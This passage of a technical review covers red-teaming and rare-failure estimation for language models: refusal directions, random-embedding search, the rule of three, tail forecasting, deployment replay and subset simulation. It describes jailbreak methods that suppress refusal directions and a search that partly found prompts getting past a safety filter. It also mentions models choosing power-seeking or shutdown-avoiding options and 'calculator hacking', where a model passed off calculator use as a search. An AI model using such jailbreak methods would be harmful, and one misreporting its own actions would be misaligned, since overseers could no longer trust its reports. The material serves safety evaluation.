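| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Suppressing up to ten random directions made no difference to the two larger models, so the directions in the table are related to refusal. But five of them leave most refusals in the 14B model unexplained. Either refusal involves more directions in that model, or the method missed the important ones. Winninger also warns that the scores come from a judging model and can change with the instructions that model is given.

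*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included safety refusals and replies that a question is too vague. Each kind had its own direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, pairs of directions typically scored 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example with a legal warning or a reminder that it isn't human.

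Mistaken refusals of harmless requests seem to be more complicated. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that capturing 80% of the variation in their activations takes substantially more directions than it does for refusals of harmful requests.

These studies report different numbers of directions, but even fifty would be few out of 5,120. Refusal seems to have a fairly low effective dimensionality when measured in activations, at least in open-weight models of this size.

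### Why random prompts don't benefit

The 2012 argument concerns variables that the searcher sets directly, such as a learning rate. Random draws cover the whole range of such a variable. A red team cannot directly set a position along a refusal direction, because it chooses tokens and the model computes the position from all of them.

Effective dimensionality depends on the choice of variables. If any variable is allowed, every failure has an effective dimensionality of 1, because it depends on a single variable, whether the system fails. This doesn't help a tester who can't set that variable.

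Suppose a device has 50 on-off switches and fails when at least 45 are on. The failure depends on a single variable, the number of switches that are on, but all 50 switches are relevant coordinates because each one affects that number. If a tester could draw the number uniformly from 0 to 50, 6 of the 51 values would cause a failure, a rate of about 12%. But the tester has to set the individual switches. If each is on or off with equal probability, the number that are on clusters around 25, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and reaches 45 about twice in a billion tests.

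Arditi and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen 1.8B. When they added a string of random tokens to each of 128 harmful instructions, activity along the refusal direction stayed high. It fell to about the level of harmless instructions when they instead added a string that an optimization method had tuned to cause jailbreaks. This evidence comes from one model and one tuned string, but it fits the switch example, in which random changes rarely move the total far.

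A direction can still be useful as a score for adaptive search. If the device displayed how many switches were on, the tester could flip them one at a time, keep each flip that raised the number, and cause a failure within 46 tests. The effects of tokens don't simply add up like this, but a score can still guide the search. Wollschläger and colleagues tuned strings partly to reduce activity along one of their independent directions, and the resulting prompts succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as suppressing the direction inside the model. Prompts can therefore change activity along such a direction, but this search used readings from inside the model at every step.

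Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that when researchers alter a model's activations directly, the result almost surely matches no prompt. Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context window, and each produces its own point in the continuous space of activations. Shifting one of these points along a direction almost never lands exactly on another.

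The theorem concerns only exact matches, which a jailbreak doesn't need. It doesn't limit how close a prompt can come, and it doesn't cover models that store their numbers at reduced precision. The accompanying experiments are more informative. In Llama 3.2 1B, prompts with many examples of harmful answers eventually got past refusal, but as the number of examples grew, the activations moved further from those produced by suppressing the refusal direction. The same failure can evidently arise in different ways inside a model.

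Mishra and colleagues also compared a simple prompt attack with direct changes to activations on 572 harmful requests. On Llama 3 8B, the prompt attack succeeded 93% of the time and the activation changes 99%. On a version trained to resist activation changes, the rates were 0% and 91%. A team that tested only activation changes would have judged the two versions almost equally weak, although users who could only write prompts would have found the second far harder to attack. These rates come from searching the answers for refusal phrases, so some of the "successes" may have been useless answers.

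### Random embeddings

A later result extends the 2012 argument to variables that the searcher can't identify. In *Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via Random Embeddings*, Wang, Zoghi and colleagues (2013) considered a function of many variables that changes only within an unknown linear subspace, such as a line or plane. If that subspace has k dimensions, a random subspace with at least k dimensions contains, with probability 1, a point where the function takes its best value.

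The case k = 1 shows why. Suppose f(x) depends only on the weighted sum w · x, and the best value occurs when that sum equals t. Pick a random direction a and search only the points ya, where y is a single number. Since w · (ya) = y(w · a), the best value occurs at

y = t / (w · a).

This point exists unless w · a is zero, which has probability 0 for a random a. The searcher now has one variable to search instead of D, and doesn't need to know w. For larger k, the same reasoning gives k equations in at least k unknowns, which almost always have a solution when the coefficients are random.

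The relevant subspace can lie at any angle to the variables, as with the rotated targets that Bergstra and Bengio mentioned. In experiments with a function that depended on only two of its 25 variables, Wang and colleagues did much better with a random embedding than with random search. Neither rotating the function nor raising the number of variables to a billion made a difference.

The method needs three conditions, and prompts don't fully meet any of them.

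In the Qwen 2.5 model whose token embeddings have 1,536 entries, a prompt of twenty tokens is a point in a continuous space of 30,720 dimensions. But only certain points in that space are prompts, and a random five-dimensional subspace misses all of them with probability 1. A searcher would have to round each point to the nearest tokens, which may be far away, and the theorem doesn't cover the rounded point.

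Rounding can still work in practice. Wang and colleagues used their method to tune an optimization program with 40 on-off settings and seven other categorical ones. It did significantly better than random search, although they had no proof for discrete variables. Most of the settings had only two values, so rounding was a much smaller change than it would be when choosing one token out of 100,000.

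The theorem requires a linear subspace of the inputs. Refusal directions are linear in the activations, but a model computes activations from tokens through many nonlinear steps, so prompts with the same position along a direction need not form a flat subspace of the input space. The theorem also requires everything outside the subspace to be irrelevant, and Winninger's results for the 14B model suggest that five directions are far from enough to meet that requirement.

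The best point in the random subspace may lie outside the permitted range of the variables. For example, if w · a is 0.01 and t is 0.5, y has to be 50. Wang and colleagues proved that if the variables run from −1 to 1 and only k of them matter, searching out to a distance of k/ε is enough to include a best point with probability at least 1 − ε. For five relevant variables and a probability of 95%, that distance is 100.

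They searched a much smaller region in their experiments. With two relevant variables and a two-dimensional subspace, that region left out the best point in 13 of 50 runs. Splitting the budget among four independent subspaces would reduce the chance of missing the best point in all four to about 0.5%.

Their bound doesn't apply to the device with 50 switches, because every switch matters. If each switch can vary continuously from −1 (off) to 1 (on), a random line moves about half of the switches up and the others down, so the total barely changes. Hardly any such line reaches the equivalent of 45 switches on before leaving the permitted range. The same problem arises when refusal depends a little on every token in the prompt.

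Even when all three conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable point exists. Wang and colleagues used Bayesian optimization to find it, but this adaptive method relies on numerical results, which a series of identical refusals doesn't provide. The closest equivalent for a red team may be a program that writes prompts from a few continuous settings, discussed later with the methods for reaching rare failures.

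### Coverage measured in activations

A team that can't set positions in activation space can still measure which positions its prompts have reached. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes six measures of this coverage. The method runs 100 harmful prompts through a model and extracts the 64 directions along which the activations vary most. Several of these directions correspond to subjects such as deception, weapons or self-harm, so they are not the same as refusal directions.

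Three of the measures treat the directions separately. One of these, for example, counts how many of the 64 directions are strongly activated by at least one test prompt. The other three measures concern combinations. One counts the pairs of directions that are active in the same prompt, as a software tester counts the pairs of values in a covering array. There are 2,016 possible pairs, and one prompt about protecting data from hackers covered 276 of them. A software tester who finds a missing pair can write a test with exactly those two values, but here the team has to guess which wording would activate both directions.

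Wei and colleagues tested whether successful jailbreaks raise coverage more than other prompts do. They added either successful jailbreaks or the same number of ordinary prompts from the same benchmark to a starting set. Averaged over three 7B models and all six measures, the jailbreaks raised coverage by 7.7% on one benchmark and 17.9% on the other, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for the ordinary prompts. Harmless prompts raised it by only 0.8% and 2.7%. Older measures, which count active units throughout the network, rose by 22% and 43% with harmless prompts, so they mostly measured how different the added prompts were.

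The evidence that jailbreaks raise coverage more than ordinary harmful prompts is weaker. In further results for one model, Vicuna 7B, ordinary prompts raised it more in 10 of 12 comparisons at the standard settings. These figures don't support Wei and colleagues' text, which describes the opposite pattern.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether coverage helps a team find failures sooner. They took a pool of attacks, 70% of which had failed, and ranked groups of them by how much coverage each group would add. With the new measures, the first half of the ranking contained an average of 110 to 115 successful attacks, depending on which measures they combined, and included 37 or 38 categories of harm. With the older measures, it contained 89 successful attacks and included 33 categories.

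Higher coverage therefore went with more failures found, though not equally on every model. On Llama 2, one version of the ranking found 74 successful attacks and the older measures found 72. Wei and colleagues report no random ordering for comparison, but they do score each ranking by how early the successes come, and a random order should score about 0.5. The new measures scored 0.66 to 0.70 and the older ones 0.56, so both probably did better than chance.

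Because 30% of the attacks succeeded, three random picks already have a 66% chance of including a success. The experiment gives little indication of how coverage would perform if only one prompt in 100,000 worked. It also ranked attacks that already existed, so it tested how to choose among prompts, not how to produce new ones.

The result also depends on the 100 prompts that define the directions. When Wei and colleagues defined the directions with prompts from two categories of harm, coverage was 25% lower for test prompts from two other categories than for test prompts from the original two. If a team leaves a kind of harm out of those 100 prompts, testing it may therefore add little to measured coverage, and coverage could be high even if the team never tested it.

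## Forecasting rare behaviour from independent random prompts

Besides finding failures, a developer needs to know how often they will occur once people use the model. Independent random prompts have an advantage here that doesn't depend on how many variables matter. As in software testing, if testing on inputs drawn independently from a known distribution produces no failures, that result puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

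### The rule of three

Suppose n independent prompts produce no failures. If the failure rate is v, this happens with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and taking natural logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − v) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When v is small, ln(1 − v) is close to −v, so v is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation to the 95% upper confidence limit the rule of three. It is a standard tool in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975.

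Like random search's chance of a hit, this limit doesn't depend on how many variables matter or how the failures are arranged. It is also weak. After 1,000 clean prompts, a team can say the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a deployment of a million prompts. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the test has a 99% chance of finding no failures, and the deployment will still produce about ten. The team would need three million clean prompts to say that the expected number of failures in the deployment is probably below one.

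*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before trusting a count of zero. A red team's count depends on how many violating answers its judge misses. If the judge misses 16.4% of them, as the MLCommons evaluator does, the upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 clean results rises from 0.3% to 0.36%.

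### Finding a failure and measuring its frequency

One failure that a team can reproduce proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, but no number of tests without a failure proves that it isn't. A single failure also doesn't show how often users will encounter the behaviour, especially if the team searched hard to find it.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much each result should change an evaluator's belief about the failure rate. Suppose an evaluator is unsure whether a model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and runs 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark. Seeing no failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, and seeing one failure multiplies them by 1.54, so neither result should change the evaluator's mind much.

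When comparing failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, finding no failures cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. Finding only one failure also favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five on average. For rare behaviour, even very large benchmarks have little statistical power. With 100,000 prompts, finding no failures can't halve the odds of the higher rate relative to half that rate if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

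Kaur applies the same calculation to skilled attackers. If an attack would succeed 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to cut the odds as much, if the unsafe model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and the safe one on 1 in 2,000. However, the evaluator has to know both of the attack's success rates, and the 90% and 10% are invented for illustration. With random prompts, the evaluator only needs to know where the prompts came from.

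### Why a clean grid gives no such limit

The earlier table of ten styles, ten topics and ten languages has 1,000 combinations. A team that tests each one once and sees no failures can't conclude that fewer than 0.3% of users' prompts will fail, because users don't spread their prompts evenly over the table.

Suppose plainly worded chemistry questions in English make up 5% of real use, and the model fails on half of them and on nothing else. The failure rate in use is then 2.5%. The grid has only one test in that cell, so it has a 50% chance of finding no failures. A thousand random draws from real use would contain about 25 failures.

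The table can also exaggerate a problem. If the model fails on every Welsh prompt, a tenth of the grid fails, even if only one user in 10,000 writes in Welsh.

To get from the cells to a rate, the team has to weight them by use:

v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …,

where wᵢ is the share of real prompts that fall in cell i and vᵢ is the failure rate within that cell. If the team gives each cell tests in proportion to wᵢ and draws the wordings from real use, it is doing the proportional sampling described in the section on software testing. The chance of a clean result is then at most (1 − v)ⁿ, so the rule of three still holds. In the example, the chemistry cell would get 50 of the 1,000 tests. Many red teams deliberately choose unusual prompts, which is sensible for finding failures but makes their success rates useless as estimates of frequency.

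### Measuring how close each prompt comes to failing

The rule of three counts all refusals equally. In the Anthropic paper *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts may produce only refusals when a team tests them, even though one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other has a one in a billion chance.

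Such small probabilities take little compute to measure if the harmful answer is a particular sentence. The model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence without sampling any answers.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of one in a million scores −2.6, a probability of 1% scores −1.5, and a probability of 90% scores 2.3. The score has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores never gives a probability above 1.

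They then assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a,

which converts back to a forecast for the most dangerous of n prompts.

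Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. If the trend is a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the score by the same amount, which here shrinks the exponent by a third. One prompt in 10,000 should then reach about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. A team that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 such prompts would almost certainly see nothing harmful, but it could forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts would elicit a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

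The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is straight in the tail. They expect it in language models by analogy with the way training loss falls as computation grows, so the main support for the assumption is how well the forecasts work.

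### How good the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024 and now several generations old. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

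For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each sample, which is equivalent to assuming that −ln p has a log-normal distribution. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. The factors in brackets come from unrounded errors.

| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n prompts | 1.7 (47 times) | 2.4 (235 times) |
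| Share of prompts above a given elicitation probability | 0.8 (6 times) | 3.7 (4,500 times) |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per prompt | 1.3 (19 times) | 2.5 (330 times) |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was still 1.7, so the other 28% must have been off by a typical factor of more than 1,000. The straight-line method forecast too low a figure in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

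The last row of the table shows a risk that a search for one powerful jailbreak would miss. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, no single prompt is much use to an attacker, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding that the share of harmful requests that succeed rises predictably with the number of randomized attempts.

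A model can give the same information in many different words, so measuring the probability of one particular sentence misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and counted those containing a keyword specific to the substance. The average error for the highest probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. However, they extrapolated to at most 10,000 prompts and only forecast probabilities large enough to show up in sampling. This method also requires much more sampling, since 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts make a million answers. By the rule of three, a prompt with no harmful answers in 100 could still have an elicitation probability of up to 3%.

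The method also worked when no attacker was involved. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical advice, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The researchers caution that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not reflect what it would do in an open-ended task.

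The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecast picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. In settings where the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

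### Where the straight line can fail

The rule of three and the straight-line forecast both assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. Jones and colleagues ensured this by splitting one pool of generated prompts into test and deployment sets. Their results therefore show how well the method extrapolates to more prompts of the same kind, but the dangerous questions a language model generates may differ from those real users write. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove that even a tiny difference between two distributions can produce an arbitrarily large error in the tail if the deployment is large enough.

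Attackers who adapt violate the same assumption, because they keep the prompts that work, refine them and share them instead of drawing new ones at random. A jailbreak that made up one prompt in a billion before its discovery may therefore make up one in a thousand a week later. Jones and colleagues restrict their claims to attackers who don't adapt, and suggest updating the forecasts with new data after release.

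The forecast also needs a smooth tail, which the rule of three does not. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to an unusual kind that always makes the model fail, like the backdoor triggers described earlier. If ε is the share of such prompts, the chance that a test of m prompts contains none while a deployment of n prompts contains at least one is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ].

For 1,000 test prompts and 90,000 in deployment, this is 90%. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary prompts, and the line fitted through them carries no information about the other kind of prompt. In the worked example above, the forecast for 90,000 prompts would be less than 2%, although the true maximum is 100%. The rule of three would still be correct, since its limit of 0.3% is well above the actual failure rate of 0.01%. Extending the straight line beyond the sample requires assuming that the rarest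 prompts continue the pattern of the less rare ones.

Even without a separate kind of failure, the tail may not follow a straight line. The forecast is too low if high scores become rare more slowly than the line predicts, and too high if they become rare faster. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on eleven open-weight models, using real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They measured the probability that an answer began with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment size. At the size where it was furthest below the true value, it was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model.

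These are deliberately the worst cases for each model, and 44 prompts is a smaller sample than any in the Anthropic experiments. The error was unstable in a related test on the smallest Qwen3 model, where forecasts of a similar score were on average too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports more reliable forecasts of the worst case among unseen queries, but under easier conditions. It had 7,725 queries, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and used a random 30% of them to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. Nearly every request therefore had paraphrases in both sets, so the test set was very unlikely to lack a whole kind of query.

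Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method can work if common prompts carry no information about rare ones, and propose changing the model instead. They fine-tuned small models so that the highest scores fell closer to the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. But they had to include the rare kinds of prompt in the training data, so the method offers little protection against kinds nobody has thought of.

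Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, note that forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues have no guarantee. Nazeri and colleagues calculate exact confidence limits on the elicitation probability of a single fixed prompt from repeated answers to it. These limits don't depend on the shape of any tail, but they apply only to that prompt.

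### Replaying real conversations

A developer with access to its users' conversations can sample prompts from them instead of inventing a distribution. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI draws user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has the unreleased model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad answers is the forecast. After release, the same checks on real traffic show whether the forecast was right.

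OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, and made forecasts for two earlier models in retrospect. Across the three models, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

Random sampling also predicted changes in misbehaviour better than hand-picked prompts did. OpenAI keeps sets of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between two models. Replaying random conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the selected prompts predicted it in 7. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for instance, answers assisting violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 in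 real use, but rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the selected prompts.

For GPT-5.4, the simpler method of assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as replaying conversations, because many rates hardly changed. Replaying conversations worked better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than the prompts, must have caused most of this error, because the rates still differed from real use when the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model. With a perfect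 environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Drawing prompts independently from the right distribution is therefore not enough if the system under test behaves differently from the one people use.

Older prompts also made the forecasts worse. Replacing recent traffic with a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Even the recent traffic left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and programs that access the model directly. It also can't contain jailbreaks that users invent after the new model is released.

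Random replay works best for behaviour that is uncommon but not extremely rare. The 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred between 2 and 322 times per 100,000 answers in GPT-5.4's real traffic. OpenAI puts the method's lower limit at about one case in 200,000 messages.

Noticing a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 answers for new kinds and found none. They assumed their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out only kinds more common than 1 in 35,000, which would have appeared about 20 times on average. If a perfect judge had checked the same sample for a single known behaviour and found no cases, the rule of three would give a limit of about 1 in 233,000.

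A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites this as a reason to look beyond direct sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest making failures more common in the sample and correcting for the bias afterwards, which is related to the methods in the next section.

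## Reaching rare failures in steps of rising severity

Replaying a million conversations can't measure a failure that occurs once in ten million, and counting is expensive even for much more common failures. If the failure rate is v and a team runs n independent tests, its estimate of v has a relative standard error of

√((1 − v)/(nv)),

which is about 1/√(nv) when v is small. For an error of 10%, nv has to be 100, so the team needs about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 0.0001, that takes a million tests, as Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, calculates.

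This formula doesn't depend on the number of variables. That matters to engineers because their problems can have around a thousand variables, far too many for a grid. The weakness of random sampling is that the number of samples it needs is proportional to 1/v.

### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed subset simulation in 2001 to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in earthquakes. The method uses information about how close each passing test comes to failure. For example, an engineer can measure how far a roof moves even when the building survives.

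Subset simulation uses a series of rising thresholds to break the small probability of a rare failure into a product of larger ones, much as the chance of ten heads in a row is a product of ten chances of one half. A typical version has five steps.

1. Draw 1,000 inputs at random and score each by how severe the result is.
2. Keep the worst 100, and set a threshold halfway between the 100th and 101st scores. About a tenth of all inputs exceed it.
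3. Starting from each of the 100, make a chain of nine more inputs, each a small random change to the one before. If a changed input scores below the threshold, reject it and count the previous input again. The result is a new set of 1,000 inputs, all above the threshold.
4. Keep the worst 100 of the new set, raise the threshold to match, and repeat step 3.
5. Stop when at least 100 of the 1,000 inputs are failures. Multiply together one tenth for each threshold and the share of failures in the last set.

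If a tenth of the inputs pass each of three thresholds and a tenth of the last set fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The first set takes 1,000 tests and each of the three later sets takes 900, so the total is 3,700. This estimate is less precise than one from a million random tests. For a failure rate of one in a million, *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) estimates that the method needs about 800 times fewer tests than random sampling to reach the same precision.

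The multiplication is valid only if the chains follow the original distribution above each threshold. If each variable comes from a bell curve centred on 0, the program always accepts a change towards 0 and sometimes rejects a change away from it. For instance, it accepts a move from 1 to 1.5 54% of the time, the ratio of the curve's heights at those points. Without this rule, the chains would drift towards extreme inputs. MAP-Elites also makes changed copies of stored inputs, but it doesn't track how probable they are, so its results don't give a failure rate.

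In Zuev's first example, a system has two such variables and fails when their sum exceeds 9, which happens with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Subset simulation estimated this probability as 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰ from 9,100 tests. The same number of random tests would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding a failure. Subset simulation can far exceed the ceiling of nv because it uses the sum to identify which passing inputs are closest to failing.

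In a second example, the system fails when the sum of a thousand variables is too high. The outcome depends on a single direction, the sum, but every variable contributes equally, so no small group decides the result. Subset simulation still accurately estimated failure rates below 10⁻⁵, where random sampling with the same number of tests became unreliable.

### Turning random numbers into prompts

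Prompts are harder to change by small amounts than numbers are, because they consist of separate tokens. RARETRAP, which *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* introduced in September 2026, avoids this problem by generating every prompt from 200 random numbers and applying subset simulation to those numbers.

A model called the surrogate supplies a vocabulary and its token embeddings. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, the program calculates a point in the embedding space,

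e = m + SQRz,

and picks the token whose embedding is nearest. Here z is the list of 200 numbers, each from a bell curve, and R is a random rotation that differs from position to position. Q is a random projection into the larger embedding space, S stretches the result to match how the surrogate's embeddings vary, and m is their average. The program draws R and Q once and then keeps them fixed, so the same 200 numbers always give the same prompt. Nothing in the procedure makes the 40 tokens form a sentence.

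The model under test only has to answer the prompts, so the method also works on commercial models. An open-weight model can serve as its own surrogate.

The researchers looked for two kinds of failure that waste computing power but are not jailbreaks: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition. They scored repetition by multiplying the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences and subtracting the product from 1. They set the threshold at 0.99, which an answer reaches if only a fifth of its sequences of each length are distinct.

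### The rates RARETRAP found

RARETRAP first tries 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them cause the failure, it reports that share and stops. Otherwise it goes on to 1,000 prompts and raises the threshold in steps. The table shows the results with the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, so the prompts came from the same distribution for every model.

| Model | Over-long answers | Queries | Repetitive answers | Queries |
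|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 200 | 44.5% | 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 200 | 22.5% | 200 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 1,900 | 7.4% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 1,900 | 5.0% | 1,900 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 1,900 | 6.4% | 1,900 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.6% | 1,900 | 2.3% | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93% | 2,800 | 1.8% | 1,900 |
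| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 | 0.61% | 2,800 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 | 5.7% | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 1,900 | not tested | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high reasoning effort) | 0.034% | 3,700 | not tested | – |

In a second test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium effort with a 6,000-token limit, the rate was 0.023%. The commercial models sampled their answers, so their rates reflect chance in both the prompts and the answers. The open-weight models always chose the most probable token.

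The over-long answers from GPT-5.4 were nearly all hidden reasoning, which used up the whole budget before the model wrote anything for the user. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts but only about 30% by the last step, so the search was partly finding prompts that got past the filter.

The researchers compared RARETRAP with direct random sampling on four combinations of model, surrogate and behaviour, running RARETRAP five times on each. In all four cases, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. The researchers don't claim this accuracy for much lower rates, which they couldn't check.

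The estimate from a single run can be far from the true rate. Qwen3-14B's estimated rate was 0.39% for answers of at least 20,000 tokens but 0.76% for answers of at least 32,768. The true rate can't be higher for the longer length, because every answer that reaches it also reaches the shorter one. Chance or some difference between the runs must explain why the second estimate was about twice the first.

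Random search would probably have found each of these failures with the same number of queries. Even at the lowest rate, 0.023%, it would have had a 58% chance of finding at least one failure in 3,700 queries. RARETRAP was better at measuring the rate and collecting examples. In the high-effort test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 335 of the 1,000 results in the last set were failures, though many probably came from similar prompts. Random sampling would have produced about one failure with the same number of queries, and would have needed about 300,000 queries to measure the rate to within 10%.

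### Where the 200 dimensions come from

The researchers built the generator so that all 40 tokens depend on the same 200 numbers. With 4,096-entry embeddings, 40 positions have 163,840 coordinates, but the generator reaches only a 200-dimensional slice of that space before rounding to tokens. The slice would have 200 dimensions even if a model's failures depended on every token in a complicated way, so RARETRAP's success is not evidence that the model's failures have low effective dimensionality. The experiments also don't test whether only a few of the 200 numbers matter.

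Like the random embeddings described earlier, the generator restricts the search to a random subspace. That subspace doesn't have to contain the worst possible prompt, because the aim is to measure how often the generator's prompts cause failures. However, the measured rate then depends on the generator as much as on the model.

To test how much the embedding-based map matters, the researchers replaced it with a plain random projection that ignores how the embeddings vary. They used each of four models as its own surrogate and fed the same 100 lists of numbers through both maps. With the embedding-based map, more than half of Nemotron-Nano-9B's answers reached the limit of 20,003 tokens. With the plain projection, the median was 592 tokens, and at least 95% of answers had no more than about 843. DeepSeek's median hardly changed, but at least a quarter of its answers reached the limit with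 the embedding-based map, compared with fewer than 5% with the plain projection. OLMo's median answer was longer with the plain projection, at 125 tokens compared with 70.

Changing the surrogate can make a similar difference. When Nemotron-Nano-9B was its own surrogate, its rate of over-long answers was 54.5%, 59 times the rate in the table. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, Qwen3-14B's rate rose with the number of dimensions, from 0.08% at 100 to 0.39% at 200 and 0.55% at 400. Lengthening the prompt from 40 tokens to 80 cut Qwen3-14B's rate to 0.09% but raised DeepSeek's from 16% to 26%.

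The researchers therefore describe their figures as controlled measurements for comparing models, not as forecasts of how often users will see these failures. A developer could use the figures to check whether a new version of a model does better than the last one on the same generator.

### Rare outputs from random inputs

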